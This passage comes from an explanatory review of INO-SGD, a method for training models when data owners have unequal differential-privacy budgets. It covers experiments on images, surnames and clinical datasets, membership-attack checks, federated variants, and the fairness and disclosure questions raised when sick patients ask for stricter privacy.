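In these single-process experiments, the owners had the following data and budgets.

| Data | Owners | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | One with 0 to 4, one with 5 to 9 | ε = 0.1 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10, stricter | Ten, with one class each | ε = 0.5 to 5 |
| CIFAR-10, looser | Ten, with one class each | ε = 6 to 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100, with one class each | ε = 1 to 10 |
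| Fish and vehicles | Two, with five classes each | ε = 1 and 5 |
| Surnames from 18 countries | One with the largest country, one with the rest | ε = 3 and 2 |

On MNIST, fish and vehicles, and CIFAR-10 with looser budgets, INO-SGD improved strict owners' accuracy by about 10 points over IDP-SGD, with no noticeable loss for loose owners. The strict owners' results also began to improve earlier in training. In the digit experiment, the early drop for the strict owner's 3s lasted about 1,500 steps instead of 3,000.

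INO-SGD raised overall accuracy by 2.3 points on fish and vehicles and by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 with looser privacy budgets. Both gains are larger than the variation between runs. However, the CIFAR-10 setting gave little formal privacy protection, since even the strictest owner had ε = 6.

On CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with stricter budgets, recall rose most for the owners with the strictest budgets, partly in exchange for a moderate drop for those with the loosest. Tian and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between an owner's budget and its change in recall on both datasets (p < 0.001).

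Part of that pattern on CIFAR-10 may come from the classes. The budgets follow the order of the class labels, so the five strictest owners hold aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. Boenisch and colleagues found that birds, cats and deer were the three hardest classes under equal budgets. A method that favours high-loss records would help those classes whatever their budgets. Tian and colleagues therefore repeated the test, assigning classes to owners at random in each run, and the strict owners still gained more.

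A run in which all owners have the same privacy budget would have separated the two effects more cleanly, but none of the listed settings includes one. If INO-SGD raised overall accuracy in that run too, some of its advantage would come from a general focus on difficult records rather than from repairing unequal budgets.

The surname experiment is a weak test of unequal budgets. The strict owner holds about 10,700 names from 17 countries, more than the loose owner's 9,408 from one country, and their budgets are close, so the two should have similar influence. The task is hard mostly because the strict owner's names are spread over many small classes. Tian and colleagues report the same trends on surnames as on images, but show them only as curves.

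In some runs, each record had its own privacy budget, drawn from near the average for its class. In others, an owner held 90 or 70 per cent of its data from one class and the rest from other classes. INO-SGD still helped owners with strict budgets in both cases. It also helped when 10 per cent of the labels on the fish and vehicle pictures were wrong. This is a useful check because a mislabelled record tends to have a high loss and so keeps its full weight. Further experiments used clinical data, with stricter budgets for the owners of likely positive cases.

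Further tests replaced parts of the algorithm. Ranking the batch at random or by lowest loss first did worse than ranking by highest loss first, so the order matters, not just the smaller sum. Even some loose owners did better with the highest-loss order, because their difficult records kept more weight. A tail with stepped weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 0 worked about as well as the smooth one. INO-SGD also improved results with per-record adaptive clipping, which lengthens easy records' gradients and so increases the effect of reducing the weight on low-loss records.

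### What membership attacks found

To check the privacy guarantee in practice, Tian and colleagues ran the LiRA attack with 512 shadow models. The attack's scores were between 0.563 and 0.571 for strict owners and between 0.580 and 0.663 for loose ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the test with budgets of ε = 1 and ε = 5, the scores were 0.563 and 0.663. The attack worked about equally well against IDP-SGD, as the proof predicts.

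These scores average over all of an owner's records, so they could hide a few that are much easier to detect. High-loss records are worth checking because *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* found that, under ordinary DP-SGD, the records with the highest losses get the weakest protection in practice, though still within the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the class with the lowest test accuracy had an average ε 44.2 per cent higher than the class with the highest test accuracy.

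INO-SGD keeps these records at full weight and reduces the weight of the others. It may therefore bring strict owners closer to the limit they agreed to, while loose owners with easy records end up further below theirs. Under Sample, it also has the weakness that Kaiser and colleagues found, where an owner's actual risk depends partly on the budgets that others choose.

### Balance against overall accuracy

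A longer tail makes the owners' results more equal but eventually lowers everyone's accuracy, because it weakens the signal while the noise stays the same. In the earlier example, the loose owner contributes an average of 190 records per batch and the strict owner 19. Giving them equal influence would mean cutting the loose owner's share to 19, which reduces the total from 209 to 38. The signal would be more than five times weaker against the same noise.

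Tian and colleagues argue that IDP-SGD does not yet face this trade-off, because some of the gradients it adds are harmful, and removing them improves both balance and overall accuracy. They found that both improved with tails of up to about half the batch's total length. In a separate discussion, they place the turning point at a tail length of 100. For fish and vehicles, that would be 39 per cent of the total length of about 256, and overall accuracy dropped quickly beyond it.

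The paper also compares INO-SGD with lowering every owner's budget towards the strictest one, measuring imbalance by the standard deviation of recall across owners. At any given level of imbalance, INO-SGD had higher overall accuracy. This is a weak test, since the alternative method leaves privacy budget unused by design.

No theorem establishes how much a strict owner will gain or how little a loose owner will lose. The results depend on the choice of tail, and the guarantee assumes that the trainer chose it before seeing the data. The reported results use the tail length that gave the largest combined improvement in balance and accuracy. A trainer with private data could find that length only by trying several, and five trial runs with the same settings would use five times the Rényi budget of one. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they, like others in the field, leave out this privacy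 loss.

For tight privacy budgets, the INO-SGD paper suggests fixing α and β at 1 and setting the tail to a fixed percentage of the expected batch length. Its tests suggest that a moderate tail would rarely do harm, but the gains without tuning would probably be smaller than the published ones. Tuning also uses privacy budget, which affects strict owners most because they have the least to spare.

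### Ranking records that stay with clients

INO-SGD needs to compare the losses of all the records in a batch, which is easy when one party holds them. In federated training, each client could run INO-SGD on its own records without coordination. That might improve the model on a client's harder records, but it would not shift influence from clients with loose privacy requirements to clients with strict ones, because a strict client would only reduce its own contribution.

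A trusted server could apply the method to whole clients. In Lange and colleagues' system, the server already receives every client's update before adding noise. If each client also reported the current model's loss on its data, the server could rank the clients and weight their clipped updates. The proof would still hold, because a client's loss depends only on its own data and the model the server sent. But the server could not check the reported losses, so a client could keep its full weight by overstating its loss. With about 30 clients in a round, a few false reports could matter.

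Without a trusted server, the losses also need protection. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020) describes a training method that favours clients with high losses and requires each selected device to send its loss to the server. The paper also describes an alternative that finds the cutoff between high and low losses through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only sums. This hides the individual losses but not the cutoff, which still depends on private data.

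*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to protect that cutoff too. In each round, the clients jointly compute a noisy histogram of their losses, and the server uses it to estimate the cutoff. The server then averages only the updates from clients whose loss is above the cutoff. This minimizes the average loss over the worst-served clients, an objective closely related to INO-SGD's. Across a wide range of privacy budgets, the method had lower error than federated averaging on the worst-served clients and similar average error.

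Pillutla and colleagues keep only the clients with the highest losses, a rule that INO-SGD has to avoid. They can use this rule because their noisy cutoff is already private when clients are selected. Whether a client passes then depends only on its own loss and the published cutoff, so adding a client cannot push another out. Their method needs an extra query in every round, whereas INO-SGD's ranking needs none. They also give every client the same privacy guarantee, so their results do not show how the method treats clients that require stronger privacy.

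The same idea could extend to records with individual budgets. Each client would add its sampled records to a shared histogram of losses, with each record adding its clipping threshold to its bin instead of 1. A strict owner's record would then use less budget in the histogram by the same proportion as in the gradient sum, which avoids the problem that plain counts cause under Scale. From the noisy histogram, each client could estimate the total clipping threshold of the records with lower losses than each of its own, and use it to weight its gradients locally.

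The histogram would have to be coarse. In the example with 209 records per batch, a threshold of 1 and a noise scale of 4, four bins would hold about 52 records each. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8 to each bin would leave the ranking usable and increase every owner's Rényi privacy loss by a quarter. Halving that noise would double the loss compared with using no histogram. In the method of Pillutla and colleagues, the error in the cutoff shrinks in proportion to the number of clients, so the method suits thousands of phones far better than a few hospitals.

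## Medical data: when the sensitive group asks for more privacy

In medicine, the people with the most reason to ask for strict privacy may be those whose disease the model is meant to detect. Tian and colleagues tested this situation on two medical datasets by giving smaller privacy budgets to the records of likely positive cases. The researchers chose these budgets, not the patients, so the results matter in practice only if sick people would ask for more protection than healthy people, which is uncertain.

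### Two clinical experiments

Cardiotocography records a fetus's heartbeat and the mother's contractions. The dataset has 2,126 recordings, each summarized as a row of numbers and labelled normal, suspicious or pathological. Tian and colleagues set ε = 3 for pathological recordings, 4 for suspicious ones and 5 for normal ones. They trained a small network with the Sample form of IDP-SGD, and then with INO-SGD, which gives less weight to records with a low loss.

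These budgets are close together, so by the Rényi formula a normal recording enters training only about 1.6 times as often as a pathological one. The protection also differs little. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts at even odds could become 95 per cent sure that a pathological recording was in the training set, and 99 per cent sure that a normal one was.

The pathological class's disadvantage probably comes far more from its rarity than from its stricter privacy requirements. The full dataset has 1,655 normal recordings and only 176 pathological ones. Most of the disadvantage would remain if every recording had the same privacy budget, and INO-SGD would probably help in that case as well.

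In a cleaner test, Tian and colleagues took 1,341 chest X-rays each of healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. One owner held the healthy images at ε = 5, and another held all the pneumonia images at ε = 0.5. At these budgets, the same attacker could become 99 per cent sure about a healthy person's X-ray but only 62 per cent sure about a pneumonia patient's.

This run used Scale. Based on the clipping thresholds that Tian and colleagues calculate for similar privacy budgets, a healthy image could have roughly ten times the influence of a pneumonia image. The 2,682 pneumonia images make up two thirds of the data, but together they would then have about a fifth of the influence of the 1,341 healthy images.

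Tian and colleagues report that on both clinical datasets, as on images, INO-SGD helped the owners with strict privacy budgets, while overall performance stayed level or improved. For cardiotocography, they measured overall performance with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. A model that labelled every recording in the full dataset normal would have an accuracy of 78 per cent but a balanced accuracy of only 33 per cent.

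They also found that pneumonia was fairly easy to detect, because the classifier used image features from a network already trained on other pictures. The strict owner's results dropped early in training, which left some of the budget for recovery.

The clinical evidence is limited. Tian and colleagues show these results as learning curves, without a table of final accuracies, and do not quantify the clinical gains. The improvement of about 10 points they report for owners with strict privacy requirements comes from digits and everyday photographs. As in their other experiments, they report no run with equal privacy budgets, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gap the unequal budgets cause.

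The size of the gain matters in a clinic. If unequal budgets lowered a model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) from 90 to 80 per cent, it would miss 200 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients instead of 100. A trainer could reduce the number of missed patients by lowering the score at which the model flags an X-ray, but this would cause more false alarms among healthy people. Tian and colleagues did not test this simple fix, which would need separate X-rays from sick patients to set the new cutoff.

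### Do sick people ask for more privacy?

The reason to expect this is the harm a leak can do. Tian and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 on disease stigma and on data privacy and civil rights, and argue that exposure can lead to discrimination or denial of services. They expect similar caution from students with marginalized backgrounds, people who discuss sensitive topics on social media, and people with poor credit histories. This explains why someone might want a strict privacy budget, but it doesn't show which budgets people would pick if a hospital asked them.

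The usual split of 34 per cent strict, 43 per cent medium and 23 per cent loose budgets doesn't answer that question either. Tian and colleagues trace it to Alaggan and colleagues, whose paper is about methods for individualized privacy. For the broader claim that people's preferences differ, they cite two studies from 2005. Jensen, Potts and Jensen compared internet users' reported privacy practices with their behaviour, and Berendt, Günther and Spiekermann made a similar comparison for online shopping.

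Both studies are two decades old, and neither was about patients deciding whether to share medical records. They also measure stated preferences and behaviour separately, and a privacy budget is a stated preference. A patient who ticks "high privacy" on a form might still share the same information freely elsewhere.

The split also gives only the number of people who want strong privacy, and doesn't link that preference to their health. Tian and colleagues think the split suits tasks with less sensitive data, such as suggesting emoji, where differences in privacy preference come mostly from personality. If personality also explained most of the differences for medical data, the patients who want strong privacy would be spread across sick and healthy people, and the sick would lose much less accuracy.

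Sick people also have a reason to choose looser privacy budgets, because they benefit most from a model that recognizes their disease. Tian and colleagues note that hospitals that train a model together often use it too, so they would choose the loosest budget they find acceptable. Tian and colleagues also expect some owners to regret a strict choice once they see how poorly the model works for them.

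The link between illness and strict budgets could therefore be strong, weak or reversed, depending on the disease. The link seems most plausible for heavily stigmatized conditions. Pneumonia is not an obvious example, so in the X-ray experiment it is best read as a stand-in for a more sensitive diagnosis.

### When the budget gives away the diagnosis

If budgets follow diagnoses as closely as they do in these experiments, a patient's budget reveals the diagnosis. Anyone who learned that an X-ray had ε = 0.5 would know that it showed pneumonia.

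A patient's choice of privacy budget can reveal a lot about their diagnosis even when the two are only loosely linked. Suppose 5 per cent of patients have a disease, and 90 per cent of them choose the strict budget, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Learning that a patient chose the strict budget triples the odds that they have the disease and raises the probability from 5 to about 14 per cent. The trained model could reveal less. At ε = 0.5, ignoring δ, it can change the odds between two possible diagnoses by a factor of at most 2.7, which is the product of 1.65 for removing the patient's record and 1.65 for adding one with the other diagnosis.

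Boenisch and colleagues would let only the trainer know the budgets. The trainer already holds the records, so the budgets give it no more sensitive information than it has. If the budgets must be published, they recommend adding noise to make the published figures differentially private too. They also cite research that found it impractical to determine a model's privacy guarantee by querying it.

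Their argument does not apply to federated training, where the server has no access to the records. In Lange and colleagues' system, the server needs every client's budget to set the sampling rates. When the client is one person's phone, the budget may be the most revealing thing the server learns about that person's health. A hospital's sudden switch to a stricter budget could point to an outbreak.

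One way around this is to give the same budget to everyone who took a particular test, whatever the result. A patient's budget would then reveal only that they had the test. A shared budget would also remove the gap in influence between sick and healthy patients that comes from different budgets. But it would have to suit the most cautious patients, which would lower accuracy for everyone.

### Accuracy by patient group

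Research on private medical models usually groups patients by something other than how much privacy they ask for. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, lists studies that compare patients by age, sex and race. Two of its measures suit this problem well. The underdiagnosis rate compares how often a model misses disease in different groups, and the overdiagnosis rate compares how often it raises false alarms. The review found that most studies report fairness at only one privacy level and that fairness is rarely a design goal. Almost none reweight patient groups.

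A study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared private image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same accuracy and found similar gaps between groups. On chest X-rays, the private models' scores for patient groups were not systematically worse. The researchers averaged each model's parameters over training before comparing groups, because the noise in DP-SGD otherwise makes the gaps hard to measure. They conclude that training more accurate models can reduce the conflict between privacy and equal results.

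That finding does not settle the question for unequal budgets. Comparing models at equal accuracy ignores the accuracy lost to privacy, and that loss still affects patients. Aiming for higher overall accuracy also works less well when budgets differ, because one class can lose much of its accuracy while the average hardly changes, as happened with the aeroplanes.

In a larger evaluation, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (January 2026) tested private classifiers on 120,068 chest X-rays from five collections. It compared AUROC for demographic subgroups at the strictest privacy budget, ε ≤ 1, with AUROC for the same subgroups without privacy. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a sick patient's X-ray a higher score than a healthy patient's.

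AUROC by age or sex would not reveal the harm that worries Tian and colleagues. Each subgroup contains both sick and healthy patients, and AUROC can't be calculated for pneumonia patients alone because it requires both. It also ignores the cutoff for flagging an X-ray, so a model that ranked patients well but called too many healthy would have a good AUROC and still miss many cases. If budgets depend on diagnosis, a study also needs to report sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model clears), preferably for each budget group.

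### Who should bear the cost

Suppose a model misses more pneumonia because the pneumonia patients in its training data asked for more privacy. One defence is that these patients received the protection they chose, and the trainer used everyone's records as fully as their owners allowed. To even out the results, INO-SGD reduces the influence of people who accepted a greater privacy risk, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the model worse on those people's data. A healthy person who accepted ε = 5 could reasonably object to more false alarms in return.

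The problem with this defence is that each patient's choice has little effect on the outcome. In the X-ray experiment, if one pneumonia patient moved from ε = 0.5 to ε = 5, the influence of the whole group would rise by about a third of one per cent. Patients' accuracy depends almost entirely on what other people choose, including healthy people, whose looser budgets can make the model worse for the sick. Someone filling in a consent form can't know how much accuracy they will lose by choosing a strict budget.

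Tian and colleagues object on behalf of later patients. If a medical institute trains a model for a stigmatized disease, people with the disease who come to the clinic afterwards bear the consequences of its mistakes, even though they never chose a privacy budget. Tian and colleagues add that the model is meant to detect the disease, so doing well on people without it is not enough.

This objection is hard to answer for a diagnostic model, but it doesn't justify weakening anyone's privacy guarantee. Later patients depend on today's patients being willing to share their records. If trainers overrode strict budgets, people with stigmatized diseases might refuse to take part, and the model would learn nothing from them. The trainer can still reduce the influence of healthy records, recruit more patients with the disease, or decide the model isn't good enough to use.

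A third worry is that the loss of accuracy pushes people to give up privacy. Sick people would have to choose between protecting their records and having a model that works for people like them, a choice healthy people wouldn't face. Tian and colleagues suggest that trainers could pay owners more for accepting looser privacy budgets, but these payments would put the most pressure on people who need the money.

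The best reply is that paying patients for looser privacy budgets is fair, because those budgets make their records more valuable to the trainer. One patient's choice also barely changes the model, so a well-informed patient has no medical reason to loosen a budget. But if only five hospitals train a model together, one hospital's budget can largely determine how well the model serves patients like its own. That hospital is under pressure to loosen its budget, and it makes the choice for patients who may disagree.

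Boenisch and colleagues want trainers to explain the risks openly, and a regulator to ensure that even people with the loosest privacy preferences keep enough protection. These measures would limit how much privacy someone could give up for money or out of worry about accuracy. They would not make the model more accurate for owners who choose strict privacy. Those owners would need a separate safeguard, such as a minimum sensitivity that the model must reach for each group before a hospital uses it.

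Official guidance concentrates on the privacy side. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the US standards agency's main document on the subject. An executive order on AI called for it in October 2023, a draft followed that December, and the final version replaced the draft in March 2025. It is meant to help practitioners of all backgrounds think about differentially private software. It arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and lists "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into a working system.

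Individual privacy budgets add hazards of this kind, such as letting the server learn who asked for more protection. A hospital can use the guidelines to examine the guarantee it offers, but it still has to decide how many missed diagnoses it will accept among the patients who asked for the most privacy.
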